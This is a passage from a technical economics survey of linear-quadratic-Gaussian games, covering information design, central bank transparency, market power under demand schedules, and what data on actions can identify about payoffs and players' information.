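The objection is convincing in the first two games, where players who know only their own state cause no excess volatility. It is much weaker in the market with r = −1. There, a firm that knows only its own demand plays 0.8(θ + ν), because it expects its rivals to share only a quarter of any change in its demand. Total output is then more than twice as volatile as under full information, although no firm has an unusual signal.

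Even in this market, knowing θ + ν cannot produce aggregate fluctuations when θ is constant. Separate signals about θ and ν cannot produce them either if the errors in the signals about ν are independent across players. Players' estimates of their own shocks then average to zero, so the average action is the same as in the game with only a common state, and the earlier bound still applies.

A referee raised a stronger version of the objection with Benhabib and colleagues. Firms could ask some of their customers how much they would buy at a given price, and so learn exactly the combination of shocks that matters for their output. In the notation used here, each firm would learn sν + rA and produce that amount. Averaging over firms gives A = rA, so A = 0 and sentiment has no effect unless r = 1. Benhabib and colleagues accept this, but reply that sentiment can matter again if firms face an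 additional source of uncertainty.

Another reply is that markets may create the required signals. *On the Nature and Stability of Sentiments* (Chahrour and Gaballo, 2015) shows that such signals can arise in a simple monetary model in which people learn from prices. It also shows that vanishingly small common shocks can cause sizeable fluctuations, as in the limit where σθ goes to zero.

Angeletos and La'O argue that people must be unable to communicate well enough to reach the same expectations, but that the exact form of the signals is not essential. They add that different sets of beliefs about others' beliefs can produce the same outcomes, so an analyst cannot tell from data on outcomes which set people hold. This supports looking at all possible information, but it does not make the most volatile case likely.

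### When players can condition on a price

Players in an LQG game choose their actions before they see the average action. In some markets, such as treasury and electricity auctions, participants instead submit a schedule of the quantities they would trade at each price, so their trades can depend on a price that reflects what everybody else knows.

In the example with r = 0, players see 3θ + ν and play half of it, so the average action is 1.5θ. If players also saw this average, they could work out θ and then ν, and each would want to play θ + ν instead. This would reduce volatility from 2.25 to 1.

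The argument extends to any information. If players can condition on A, their average action satisfies

A = rA + s × (average expectation of θ + ν) + k.

Taking expectations conditional on the average action A removes the individual shocks, because their mean is zero for every value of A, and leaves (1 − r)A = sE[θ | A] + k. The variance of E[θ | A] is at most σθ², so aggregate volatility w is at most s²σθ²/(1 − r)², the same bound as without individual shocks.

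Bergemann and colleagues (2021) study a finite number of buyers who submit demand schedules. Buyer i gets θᵢq − pq − ½q² from buying q units at price p, where θᵢ can have common and individual parts. The price is β times the total quantity bought. A buyer's market power is the gap between the value of one more unit and its price, as a share of the price. It would be 0 for price-taking buyers and 1 for a single buyer.

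They find that, with N buyers, market power can take any value of at least −1/(2βN), even if all buyers have almost complete information. This is because buyers learn from the price. If a high price is good news about the value of the good, buyers reduce their demand less when the price rises. Anyone who tries to buy more then pushes the price up further, so each buyer has a stronger reason to hold back. Tiny errors in the buyers' information determine how buyers interpret the price, and therefore how much market power they have.

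The variance of the price, by contrast, has a firm limit. If l is market power and σ̄² is the variance of the buyers' average shock,

Var(p) ≤ [βN/(1 + βN(1 + l))]² σ̄².

The fraction in square brackets is below 1 for every possible l, so the price always varies less than the average shock. For example, with three buyers and β = 3, market power can be anything from −0.06 upwards. The variance of the price is at most 81% of σ̄² if market power is 0, and at most 22% if it is 1.

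Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the signals behind the most extreme results have no obvious interpretation, so they also consider signals that each concern a single shock and have independent errors. In the example with three buyers, market power then stays between 0.07 and 1, but it can still take any value in between even when the errors are very small. They derive these results for symmetric linear equilibria with normal signals and warn that other signals might make the price more volatile.

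If the same buyers choose fixed quantities instead, market power is 1/N under any information, but the price can fluctuate noticeably even if the average shock has almost no variance. An analyst who does not know what traders know can therefore predict market power only in this market and tightly bound price volatility only in the other.

### Limits on confidence in business-cycle models

Chahrour and Ulbricht (2021), in *Robust Predictions for DSGE Models with Incomplete Information*, apply the same approach to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which macroeconomists use to study business cycles. In these models, households and firms make decisions over many periods while random shocks hit the economy. Chahrour and Ulbricht replace each person's expectation with the expectation that person would have under full information, plus an error, and then ask which errors some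 information structure could produce.

The dynamic version of obedience requires the errors to average zero and to be uncorrelated with the person's present and past actions and with anything the analyst assumes the person knows. The LQG game imposes the same conditions for a single period.

In the first example of the method, firms set prices and observe their own sales. The volatility of total output is then at most a fixed fraction of the volatility of total spending, and inflation cannot be countercyclical. If firms also know the shocks to their own demand, they can work out the state of the whole economy from their sales, and output does not fluctuate.

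Their main model adds households and productivity shocks. If the analyst places no limits on the individual shocks, changes in confidence can generate any pattern of output and inflation over time. The bound for the LQG game also grows without limit as σν² rises. The theory therefore cannot rule anything out without data on individual firms.

Using estimates from American plants, Chahrour and Ulbricht set the standard deviation of quarterly shocks to a firm's demand at 0.25, about five times that of shocks to its productivity. Confidence could then cause unpredictable quarter-to-quarter changes in output with a standard deviation of up to 1.1%, about nine tenths of the figure for the United States. If the standard deviation of the demand shocks were only 0.01, the limit would fall to 0.37%.

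They also calculate how much confidence could contribute to the American business cycle. If firms know aggregate productivity but not the demand for their own goods, confidence can explain at most 51% of the fluctuations in output. This figure assumes the most favourable information, so the true share may be far smaller. If firms do know their own demand when they decide how much to produce, the maximum is 3%, whatever else they know.

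## Choosing the information structure that serves a given aim

The discussion so far has taken the players' information as given, but sometimes someone can choose it. A trade association can decide what to tell its members about demand, and a central bank can decide what to publish about the economy. Economists call the person or institution making this choice the designer. The moment restrictions are useful to a designer because they describe every outcome that some choice of information can produce.

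Bergemann and Morris solve the designer's problem by first finding the Bayes correlated equilibrium that best serves the aim, as if the designer could choose actions directly, subject to obedience. They then find signals that produce this equilibrium. In the symmetric game with a common state, this means searching a small region of the plane instead of all information structures.

### Three possible answers

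Suppose that the designer's aim is quadratic in the actions and the state, as players' average payoff is in all the games used here. Information cannot change the mean action, so it affects the expected aim only through a weighted sum of v, w and c. Replacing v by rw + sc leaves

J = pc + qw,

where the constants p and q depend on the aim and the game. The possible values of c and w lie on or above a parabola and on or below a straight line, and the two meet at no information and at full information. Let s be positive.

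If q is zero or positive, no point does better than the one directly above it on the straight line. J changes at a constant rate along that line, so one of its two ends is best, which means the designer tells players either everything or nothing.

If q is negative, the designer wants w to be as low as c allows, which leads to the parabola. There J = pc + qc²/σθ², which peaks at

c = −pσθ²/(2q).

No information is best if p is zero or negative. Full information is best if the peak lies at or beyond the full-information corner. Otherwise the peak itself is best, and players reach it with private signals whose errors are independent. By the formulas for the parabola, these signals should explain a share

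φ = p/(rp − 2qs)

of the variance of the state, which means that τx = τθφ/(1 − φ).

A noisy public signal is never strictly best, because it leads to a point either inside the region or on the straight line between the two ends, and some point on the parabola does at least as well.

Miyashita and Ui prove that these answers hold even if the designer may treat players differently and use signals that are not normal. They also show that the designer can achieve the same value of J as with the private signals, but without noise, by telling θ to a fraction φ of the players and nothing to the rest.

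### What firms should know about demand

In the market with price θ − 3A, r = −3 and s = 1, and we set σθ = 1. Each firm produces a quantity a equal to the price it expects, so its expected profit is a² − ½a² = ½a². Average profit is therefore ½μa² + ½v, and information affects only ½v, the variable profit.

Since v = c − 3w, variable profit has p = ½ and q = −3/2. It peaks at c = 1/6, where ρaa' = ρaθ² = φ = 1/3. Firms reach this peak when each has a private signal of precision ½, which also maximises the variance of individual output. Variable profit is then 1/24, a third more than the 1/32 that firms earn if they all know demand.

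Customers prefer a different information structure than firms do. With this demand slope, consumer surplus is (3/2)A², so its variable part is (3/2)w. The variable parts of consumer surplus and profit add up to ½c. The variance of the price θ − 3A is 1 − 6c + 9w.

| | No information | Private signals, τx = ½ | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable profit | 0 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Variable consumer surplus | 0 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
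| Sum of the two | 0 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Variance of the price | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Consumers lose five times what firms gain when the information structure changes from full information to the one firms prefer. If a planner gives profits a weight of ω and consumers a weight of 1 − ω, full information is best at any slope of demand as long as ω is at most 2/3. With ω = 0.8, partial information becomes best once the slope exceeds 2.

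Miyashita and Ui get different thresholds because they measure consumer surplus as A², omitting the factor of half the slope of the demand curve. When profits and consumer surplus have equal weights, partial disclosure is optimal under their formula if the slope exceeds 5. But their actual sum varies only with c, so full information always maximises it.

If the designer reveals θ to only some firms, it should tell a third of them. These firms produce θ/2 and earn a variable profit of 1/8, while the others earn none, so the average is again 1/24. Miyashita and Ui note that choosing the informed firms by lottery can make the scheme fair in advance, but that leaks do more damage than with noisy signals, because an uninformed firm needs only one informed contact to learn θ. If each firm exchanges information with four others chosen at random, average variable profit falls from 0.042 to 0.036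 with noisy signals, and to 0.033 when a third of firms know θ.

### Should firms share what they know?

Clarke found that firms never have a mutual incentive to share information when marginal costs are constant. According to Bergemann and Morris, later authors found cases for complete sharing when marginal costs rise steeply enough. In these studies, firms send their signals to a trade association, which may receive them with noise but gives every firm the same report, so the report is a public signal.

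With a continuum of firms, the association can average the private signals and learn θ exactly. It can then publish θ, say nothing, or send each firm a separate noisy report. In the market with r = −3, variable profit is:

| Precision of firms' own signals | Say nothing | Publish θ | Best private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.031 | no gain |
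| 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.031 | no gain |

An association that can only publish its information would do so only if the firms' own precision is below 1/8. If it can send private reports, some sharing is worthwhile up to a precision of 1/2. For example, if firms start with a precision of 1/4, each should get a report on θ with an independent error and a precision of 1/4, which raises the total to 1/2. The reports make firms better informed, and their independent errors limit how far all firms expand at once.

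Above ½, no report can help. Variable profit is ½(c − 3w), which is at most ½(c − 3c²), and this falls as c rises above 1/6. Firms that start with more precise signals already have a higher c, and additional information can only raise it further. In general, no sharing remains optimal when r < −1 and

τx/(τx + τθ) ≥ −1/r,

while for r ≥ −1 the firms do best to share everything. As marginal cost becomes flatter, r falls without limit in the large market and −1/r goes to zero. Silence is then best even if the firms' own signals are poor, in line with Clarke's result.

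The association must therefore know what its members know. If the firms had signals of precision ½ and the association ignored them, sending each firm the report that would be ideal for uninformed firms, each firm's information would have a total precision of 1, and variable profit would fall from 0.042 to 0.040.

Firms in a small market have another reason not to share their signals. Pooling them makes the firms' outputs perfectly correlated but still leaves the firms uncertain about demand. Suppose two firms have no costs and face a price of θ minus their total output, which gives r = −½ and s = ½. Each has a private signal of precision 1, and θ has variance 1. A firm's variable profit is here v, which is 0.080 without sharing and 0.074 if the firms pool their signals. The firms therefore prefer not to share, even though r is above −1. This differs from Bergemann and Morris, who write that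 having few firms limits the information available for sharing without changing the preference for or against it.

### Adding only a public signal

Central banks usually have to use public signals, which tell everyone the same thing. If players have no other information, the best public signal about a single state reveals it fully or not at all, because the objective J is linear along the line of public information. With several states, the best public signal may reveal some combinations of them and hide others, as Miyashita and Ui show in *LQG Information Design*.

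The problem changes if players also have private signals of a fixed precision τx. Dispersion is then τxm², where m = s/[(1 − r)τx + τy + τθ] as before, and therefore

(1 − r)w = sc − τxm².

A more precise public signal raises c and lowers m. Since m = sσθ² − (1 − r)c, each unit of c raises w by s/(1 − r) + 2τxm. More precise public information therefore serves the aim if

p + q[s/(1 − r) + 2τxm] > 0.

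If q is negative and players' private information is good compared with the public information, this condition can fail even when full information would be best.

The beauty contest is the best-known case. In Morris and Shin's payoff, the contest over closeness to others is zero-sum, so average welfare is −(1 − r)E[(a − θ)²]. Apart from a constant, this equals (1 − r)[(1 + r)c − rw]. Putting these coefficients into the condition shows that more precise public information lowers welfare when

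τy + τθ < (2r − 1)(1 − r)τx.

Morris and Shin assume no prior information, so τθ = 0. Harm then requires r > ½ and

τx/τy > 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)].

For r = 0.75 the right-hand side is 8. With a private signal of precision 16, the mean squared distance between actions and the state is:

| Precision of the public signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.063 | 0.043 |

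Welfare falls as the public precision rises to 2, and returns to its original level only when the precision reaches 8. Morris and Shin also show that the harm requires private information. Without it, the distance is 1/τy, which always falls as the public signal becomes more precise.

The harm arises because players give the public signal too much weight. At a precision of 2, the signal's weight in the best estimate of θ is 1/9, but players give it a weight of 1/3 to stay close to one another. If they all used 1/9, the mean squared distance would be 0.056, which is better than with no public signal.

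### The dispute over transparency

Many readers took this result as a warning against central bank transparency. Lars Svensson (2005), in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, objected that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, at r = 0.75. A small improvement in the public signal can therefore do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal, and households and firms are unlikely to have such an advantage over a central bank.

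Svensson also compared welfare with and without a public signal. When r is above ½, a public signal of precision τy raises welfare if τy > (2r − 1)τx, and the table above is an instance of this general rule. Since 2r − 1 is always below 1, a public signal as precise as the private ones always raises welfare.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), replying under the same title, called Svensson's comment "an important contribution". They said the original result shows that precise public information can do harm in principle, and credited Svensson with opening the debate about how much this matters in practice.

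The factor of 8 depends on the assumption that the errors in the two kinds of signal are independent. Suppose instead that all signals, private and public, share an error of variance 1, perhaps because they rely on the same flawed statistics. The private signals also have additional errors of variance 1/16, and the public signal has one of variance ½, so the private signals are only 1.4 times as precise as the public one. Players cannot reduce the shared error, so they weight the signals as they would without it. With r = 0.75, adding the public signal raises the mean squared distance from 1.063 to 1.083. A public signal can therefore do harm without being much less precise than the private ones, although the harm in this example is small compared with the error that players cannot avoid.

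The dispute concerns one payoff. Angeletos and Pavan treat the general case by comparing how players use their information with how they would use it if they all aimed to maximize welfare but could not share it. If the two uses are the same, more public or private information raises welfare. They differ in the beauty contest, because players gain from being close to others but society does not. With the shorter payoff, which omits the term rD, welfare varies with (1 − r)c, and every improvement in the public signal raises it. In the investment economy, p and q are both positive, so more precise public information always helps.

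In the 2015 version of their paper, Ui and Yoshizawa extend the comparison to symmetric games with any quadratic welfare function and find the combination of a private and a public signal that maximises welfare. Miyashita and Ui confirm that no other information structure gives higher welfare.

### Many unequal players

If players differ, a handful of moments no longer describes the outcome. *LQG Information Design* treats n players, each with a personal state θᵢ, which may be the same for all of them or only correlated. Scaling actions suitably, player i's rule is

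aᵢ = Eᵢ[θᵢ] + Σ rᵢⱼEᵢ[aⱼ],

where the sum runs over the other players. Let X contain the covariances between actions, Y the covariances between actions and states, and Z the covariances between states, which the designer cannot change. The designer chooses X and Y to maximise a weighted sum of their entries under two kinds of restriction:

- Obedience requires Xᵢᵢ = Yᵢᵢ + Σ rᵢⱼXᵢⱼ for every player.
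- The covariance matrix of all actions and states together must be positive semidefinite.

This is a semidefinite programme, which is like a linear programme except that a matrix has to be positive semidefinite. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and Miyashita and Ui use it to compute examples. If the states are normally distributed, then for any X and Y that meet the restrictions, there are normal signals that produce them.

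### Two players by hand

Two firms produce quantities a and a′ of goods that are partial substitutes. The first earns a(θ − ½a′) − ½a², where θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second earns the same with a and a′ exchanged. Each firm's expected profit is half the variance of its output, so a designer maximises their joint profit by maximising E[a² + a′²]. Under full information both firms produce 2θ/3, so E[a² + a′²] = 8/9.

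Obedience for the first firm implies that

E[aθ] − ½E[aa′] − E[a²] = 0,

and similarly for the second. Since these expressions are zero, adding any multiple of them to the aim changes nothing. Add each of them twice. After collecting terms, the aim becomes

E[a² + a′²] = 1 − E[(a + a′ − θ)²].

No information structure can therefore give more than 1, and a structure reaches 1 only if the two outputs always add up to θ. One such structure uses an error η that has variance 1 and is independent of θ. The first firm observes θ + η, the second observes θ − η, and each produces half of its signal. The outputs add up to θ and are uncorrelated. A firm that observes the signal 2a expects θ to be a and its rival's output to be 0, so it is willing to produce a.

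Each firm's output has variance ½ instead of 4/9. Neither firm's signal explains more than half of the variance of demand, but the two signals together reveal demand exactly.

The multiple of 2 solves the dual problem, which is to find the multiple that gives the lowest upper bound. For any multiple λ above 2, the same steps give an upper bound of λ²/(3λ − 2), which exceeds 1. For λ below 2, they give no bound, because the expression grows without limit as the two outputs move far apart in opposite directions.

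### The general condition for an optimum

With n players, the designer attaches a multiplier λᵢ to each player's obedience condition. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers, let Q have 1 on the diagonal and −rᵢⱼ elsewhere, and let V and W contain the designer's weights on X and Y. Adding the obedience conditions turns the aim into

E[−aᵀMa + 2aᵀNθ], with M = ½(ΛQ + QᵀΛ) − V and N = ½(Λ + W),

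where a and θ now stand for the lists of all actions and states, measured from their means. If this quadratic expression has a maximum over a for the states that can occur, its expected maximum is an upper bound on what any information can achieve. Miyashita and Ui prove that the lowest of these bounds is always attainable. An information structure with normal signals is therefore optimal exactly when, for some multipliers that give a valid bound,

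Ma = Nθ

in every realisation. In the example of the two firms, this is the equation a + a′ = θ.

If N is invertible in this condition, anyone who saw all the actions could work out the states, and Miyashita and Ui call the structure state-identifiable. If M is invertible, the states fully determine the actions and the structure is noise-free. The structure for the two firms is state-identifiable but not noise-free, because η affects how much each firm produces.

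When the aim is a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, the best structure reveals all personal states in aggregate. If there is only one common state, this holds for any quadratic aim unless giving no information is optimal. The private signals in the large market are consistent with this, because their average reveals θ.

Maximising welfare does not require noise when each personal state has a component of its own. Suppose that the two firms have independent states θ₁ and θ₂, each with variance 1. Under full information, the first firm produces 1.33θ₁ − 0.67θ₂. Under the best structure, it learns only the value of θ₁ − 0.68θ₂, without noise, and produces 1.28 times this value. The second firm gets the corresponding signal with the states exchanged. The variance of each output rises from 2.22 to 2.39. Miyashita and Ui show that in such cases full information maximises welfare only if players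 do not interact, because players who know each other's states adjust to them too much.

### Networks and colours

Suppose now that players sit in a network, all care about the same θ, and respond with the same weight r to each of their d neighbours. Suppose also that all positions in the network are interchangeable. For a designer who maximises the sum of payoffs, Miyashita and Ui find that full information is best if and only if

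rd ≥ −(H − 1)/(H + 1), where H = 1 + d/|μ|

and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who is linked to whom. H is the Hoffman bound from graph theory. In an undirected network it is a lower limit on the chromatic number, the smallest number of colours that lets every player have a different colour from all their neighbours.

| Network | Chromatic number | H | Full information best if rd is at least | Share of var(θ) each player learns at rd = −0.75 |
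|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, all linked | 4 | 4 | −0.60 | 75% |
| Five players in a circle | 3 | 2.24 | −0.38 | 29% |
| Four players in a circle | 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 17% |

Colours matter because the designer wants to keep neighbours from expanding together. If two colours are enough, one colour can receive θ + η and the other θ − η, so neighbours' errors are exact opposites. If four players are all linked to each other, their errors cannot all have a pairwise correlation below −1/3, so noise separates them less and more of it is wasted. The circle of five shows that the formula depends on the Hoffman bound rather than the chromatic number, which would put the threshold at −0.50.

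As a fully linked population grows, the threshold approaches −1, the value at which full information stops being best for firms in the continuum.

The threshold rule fails if positions are not interchangeable. In a star network, one central player is linked to all the others, who have no other links. Miyashita and Ui find that full information is best in a star when r is high or very low, but not in between. With three outer players and r = −½, full information leads the centre to play −2θ and the others to play 2θ. The centre's action already offsets its neighbours' actions, so the designer need not withhold information.

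### Whether the designer can commit

All of these calculations assume that the designer announces a rule for sending signals before learning the state and then follows it. Following the rule can be difficult even when everyone's interests seem aligned. Suppose demand in the two-firm example has a mean of 6. The firms produce 4 each on average under any information structure, and the best structure makes their total output θ + 2. But joint profit is highest when total output equals θ, so a trade association that has seen demand would like to send each firm a lower signal than the rule requires. Firms that expect this will correct for it, and the signals will no longer lead to the outputs the association planned.

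Sharing agreements also require firms to report truthfully, and Bergemann and Morris follow the earlier literature in assuming that firms commit to do so before they receive their signals. With a continuum of firms, a single false report does not change the average, but with two firms, each can gain by understating demand because its rival will then produce less.

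## Inferring payoffs and information from observed behaviour

A designer choosing the best information structure needs to know r and s, as does a government forecasting the effect of a tax. Both may have to infer these numbers from past behaviour. Bergemann and Morris suppose that the analyst has observed individual actions and the state often enough to know their means, variances and covariances. Such data identify a parameter if only one value of it fits them, and partially identify it if they rule out some values but leave more than one.

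### When the analyst knows the precisions

Suppose the analyst in the running example has data with μa = 0, v = 0.56, w = 0.52 and c = 0.6. The analyst also knows that players see a private and a public signal, each of precision 1, but doesn't know r, s or k.

As before, v − w = 0.04 is the contribution αx²/τx of private noise and w − c²/σθ² = 0.16 is the contribution αy²/τy of public noise, so the weights on the signals are αx = 0.2 and αy = 0.4. Solving the formula for the ratio of the weights for r gives

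r = 1 − αxτy/(αyτx) = 1 − 0.2/0.4 = ½.

The equation v = rw + sc then gives s = (0.56 − 0.26)/0.6 = ½, and the equation for the mean gives k = (1 − r)μa − sμθ = 0. The analyst can recover r because players who give a public signal twice the weight of an equally precise private one must want to do what others do.

The data contain more than this calculation needs, so the analyst can use the rest to check the assumed precisions. The two weights must add up to c/σθ² = 0.6. If the analyst had wrongly assumed precisions of 1 and 4, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1, and the mistake would be clear. But the check can miss other mistakes, such as assuming precisions of 0.36 and 1.44. These imply weights of 0.12 and 0.48, which add up to 0.6, and the analyst would conclude that r = 0.

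An analyst who skips this check does not need data on individuals. The average action and the state provide w and c, which give αy = 0.4 and then αx = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Bergemann and Morris impose the condition that both precisions are positive and finite only for identifying r, but identifying s requires it too. If players in the example have only a private signal of precision 1, they play sx/(2 − r), which equals x/3 both when r = s = ½ and when r = 0 and s = 2/3. If they have only a public signal, the data identify s/(1 − r) but neither r nor s.

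### Separating peer effects

Bergemann and Morris connect this result to a problem that Charles Manski described in 1993. Pupils in one class may all do well because each responds to the others' results, because they benefit from their classmates' backgrounds, or because they share a good teacher. Manski called these endogenous, exogenous and correlated effects. He showed that an economist with data on outcomes and attributes can generally measure only combinations of the three, but can measure the endogenous effect if the other two can be ruled out.

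The LQG game has only the endogenous effect, r, and Bergemann and Morris present their result as an extension of Manski's positive finding to players with incomplete information. The parallel is not exact, because Manski's model lets attributes differ within a group, whereas θ is the same for every player. If every player knows θ, the average action is an exact function of it, and an analyst can recover only s/(1 − r) from the data. In this game, an analyst can separate r from s only if players are imperfectly informed and the analyst has outside knowledge of their signals.

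Regressing individual actions on the average action A and the state θ does not identify r and s either. Since a − A is uncorrelated with both A and θ, the coefficients are 1 on A and 0 on θ whatever the true values of r and s.

### When the analyst knows nothing about the information

Without the precisions, the analyst has two equations, one for the mean and one for the variance, and three unknowns. In the running example, v = rw + sc becomes

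s = 0.933 − 0.867r,

and every r below 1 fits the data. The signals that complete each explanation come from the formulas for the recovered precisions:

| r | s | s/(1 − r) | τx | τy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 4.59 | 0.18 |

Players move against the average action in the first row, ignore it in the second and move with it in the other two. Yet actions and the state have the same joint distribution in all four games, so no amount of data on actions and the state can distinguish the games.

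The data do identify the sign of s, which is the sign of c, as long as actions vary. They also put a limit on s/(1 − r), the response of actions to the state under complete information. Dividing v = rw + sc by (1 − r)c and rearranging gives

s/(1 − r) = w/c + (v − w)/[(1 − r)c].

The last term has the same sign as c, and its magnitude can be any positive number. In the example, the response is therefore greater than 0.867, with no upper limit. If all players take the same action, v = w and the response can be calculated exactly from the data. Bergemann and Morris find a corresponding limit for k/(1 − r), which equals μa minus the product of μθ and this response, and is therefore known exactly when μθ = 0.

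The difference matters to a government that plans to publish θ. In the data, the average action rises by 0.6 for each unit of θ. After publication it would rise by 0.90 if r = −1, and by 1.53 if r = 0.9.

Bergemann and Morris describe a problem of attribution, in which actions may covary strongly with the state because players care a lot about it or because they know a lot about it. For a single decision maker, the data identify s exactly. With r = 0 the variance equation reads v = sc, so s = v/c. Bergemann and Morris's claim that the data only bound s even in this case is therefore too pessimistic. The action is s times the player's best estimate of θ, so once s is known, the action's variance shows how good that estimate is. The attribution problem arises when the action may also reflect a guess about other players.

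### When the analyst knows minimum precisions

Partial knowledge of the players' information narrows the range of r. For the data of the running example, the recovered precisions are

τx = 9/(5 − 4r)² and τy = 36(1 − r)²/(5 − 4r)².

As r rises towards 1, τx rises from 0 towards 9, and τy falls from 2.25 towards 0. A known minimum for the private precision therefore puts a lower limit on r, and a known minimum for the public precision puts an upper limit on it:

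| What the analyst knows | r | s | s/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | below 1 | above 0.07 | above 0.87 |
| τx ≥ 0.5 | 0.19 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.77 | above 0.95 |
| τy ≥ 1 | up to 0.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.87 to 1 |
| τx ≥ 0.5 and τy ≥ 1 | 0.19 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.77 | 0.95 to 1 |
| τx ≥ 1 and τy ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row shows that actions are complements. A game with r = 0 produces these data only if τx = 0.36 and τy = 1.44, so r must be positive if the analyst knows that τx exceeds 0.36, and negative if τy is known to exceed 1.44. Since the true r is ½ here, only knowledge of the private signal can determine its sign. Learning more about the public signal lowers the upper limit on r, but never below ½.

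The analyst can determine the sign of r if the known precision is above some threshold, not below it as Proposition 14 of Bergemann and Morris states. Their proof requires the variance of the noise to be small, which means high precision, and their discussion after the proposition also has the correct direction.

Their statement that the limits on s/(1 − r) converge to c/σθ² as the known precisions grow without bound also needs care. In the example c/σθ² is 0.6, which no r below 1 can produce with these data. No game fits at all once the known precisions are high enough, for instance when the analyst believes that τx is at least 1 and τy at least 1.2. The analyst then learns that something is wrong with the assumed information, the data or the model.

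### Recovering the information instead

Miyashita instead asks what an analyst can infer from the data about the players' information. The players may differ in their payoffs and in whom they respond to, and the analyst need not know either.

The answer uses what Miyashita calls canonical information structures. Each player i receives a single signal

S(i) = h(i)θ + ε(i)

with variance 1. The number h(i) is zero or positive and measures how strongly the signal depends on the state. The errors ε(i) are normal, have mean zero and are independent of θ, but different players' errors may be correlated, with covariance g(i, j). The functions h and g describe the whole structure.

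Miyashita's Theorem 2 shows that, for any payoffs, every normal outcome of a linear equilibrium under normal information can be reproduced by some canonical structure. The proof uses each player's action as the signal, scaled to have variance 1 and with its sign reversed if it is negatively correlated with the state. In the running example, this gives the earlier single report θ + ⅔ε + ⅓εi, rescaled so that h = 0.80, with an error variance of 5/14 and a covariance between two players' errors of 4/14. Miyashita's own illustration, with a private and a public signal, mistakenly squares the sum of the two noise terms here instead of adding their squares, which would give the signal a variance above 1.

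Theorem 3 shows that within this class the data determine h and g. The analyst needs to know the variance of θ and how actions are distributed at two different values of the state. Let β(i) be the change in player i's mean action per unit of θ between these two values, and let γ(i, j) be the covariance between two players' actions while θ stays fixed. Then

h(i) = |β(i)|/√(σθ²β(i)² + γ(i, i)),

and g(i, j) is γ(i, j) divided by the standard deviations of the two players' actions, with the sign reversed if the two players respond to the state in opposite directions. Two values of the state are enough because mean actions are linear in θ, and because the covariances are the same at every θ when everything is normal. If a player's mean action does not change with the state, the data still reveal the size of g(i, j) but not its sign. If the action never varies, they reveal nothing about that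 player's signal.

Neither formula contains r or s. The four games in the table above all lead to the same canonical structure, although their players see very different signals.

### How much players must know

Players choose their actions on the basis of their signals, so the signals must reveal at least as much about the state as the actions do. Let R be the share of the variance of θ that a player's information explains. Miyashita's Proposition 1 says that

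R ≥ σθ²β²/(σθ²β² + γ),

where β and γ = γ(i, i) belong to the player in question. With equal players, the right-hand side is ρaθ². In the running example it is 9/14, or 0.643, while x and y together explain 0.667. A similar bound holds for how well players can predict each other. The data guarantee that a player could predict at least 86% of the variance of another player's action, and players who see x and y can in fact predict 90%.

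The bound on R is exact if players do not interact, because each action then reveals the player's estimate of the state. Interaction creates a gap between R and the bound, because each action then also depends on the player's guess about what others will do. For example, in the game with r = 0.9 and the same data, the signals explain 83% of the variance of θ, while the bound guarantees only 64%.

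If the analyst knows the payoffs, the same kind of reasoning also yields an upper limit. Take the running example and let e be a player's estimate of θ, so that e has variance R. The covariance of a with e must equal c = 0.6, because a is based on the player's information. Multiplying the best-response rule by e then gives 0.6 = ½Cov(e, A) + ½R, so e has covariance 1.2 − R with the average action. Let wₑ be the variance of the average estimate. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the personal deviations of a and e must satisfy

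(R − 0.6)² ≤ 0.04(R − wₑ),

and the shared errors in the two averages must satisfy

(1.2 − 1.6R)² ≤ 0.16(wₑ − R²).

Dividing the first inequality by 0.04 and the second by 0.16, then adding them, eliminates wₑ and gives 42R² − 55R + 18 ≤ 0. This holds only for R between 9/14 and 2/3. The upper bound, 2/3, equals the amount that x and y explain, and players who knew more than that about the state could not have behaved this way.

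### Forecasting the effect of a tax

Miyashita uses the lower bound on R to forecast behaviour after payoffs change. Write the best-response rule as sEᵢ[θ] = a − rEᵢ[A] − k. The left-hand side has variance s²Rσθ². On the right, a has covariance w with Eᵢ[A], whose own variance is at most w. Therefore

s²Rσθ² ≤ v − r(2 − r)w.

If r is zero or positive, the last term can only lower the right-hand side, so v ≥ s²Rσθ². If r is negative, replacing w by the larger v gives

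v ≥ s²Rσθ²/(1 − r)².

Suppose that firms face no tax at first, so that r = −1 and s = 1, that θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and that firms see a private and a public signal of precision 1. The data then show v = 0.219, w = 0.156 and c = 0.375, which guarantee R ≥ 9/14. If the government takes a share t of the price, r becomes −(1 − t) and s becomes 1 − t, and the bound is

v ≥ [(1 − t)/(2 − t)]²R.

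With a tax of one half, the variance of individual output must be at least 0.071. Its true value is 0.086 if firms keep the same signals.

This matters for public finance because average tax revenue is tv/(1 − t) when θ has mean zero, and average profit is v/2. With a tax of one half, revenue is therefore at least 0.071 and profit at least 0.036. Miyashita's printed bound for profit omits the factor of ½ in his profit formula. Without that factor, the lower bound would be 0.071, which is more than the 0.043 firms actually earn.

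Miyashita's bound uses only the share R. If firms' information stays the same after the tax, the analyst can use more of the data. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, develop this approach for games with finitely many players, actions and states. They assume that the players' information, which the analyst does not observe, is the same in the original game and the new one. They show that finitely many linear inequalities describe the possible outcomes in the new game.

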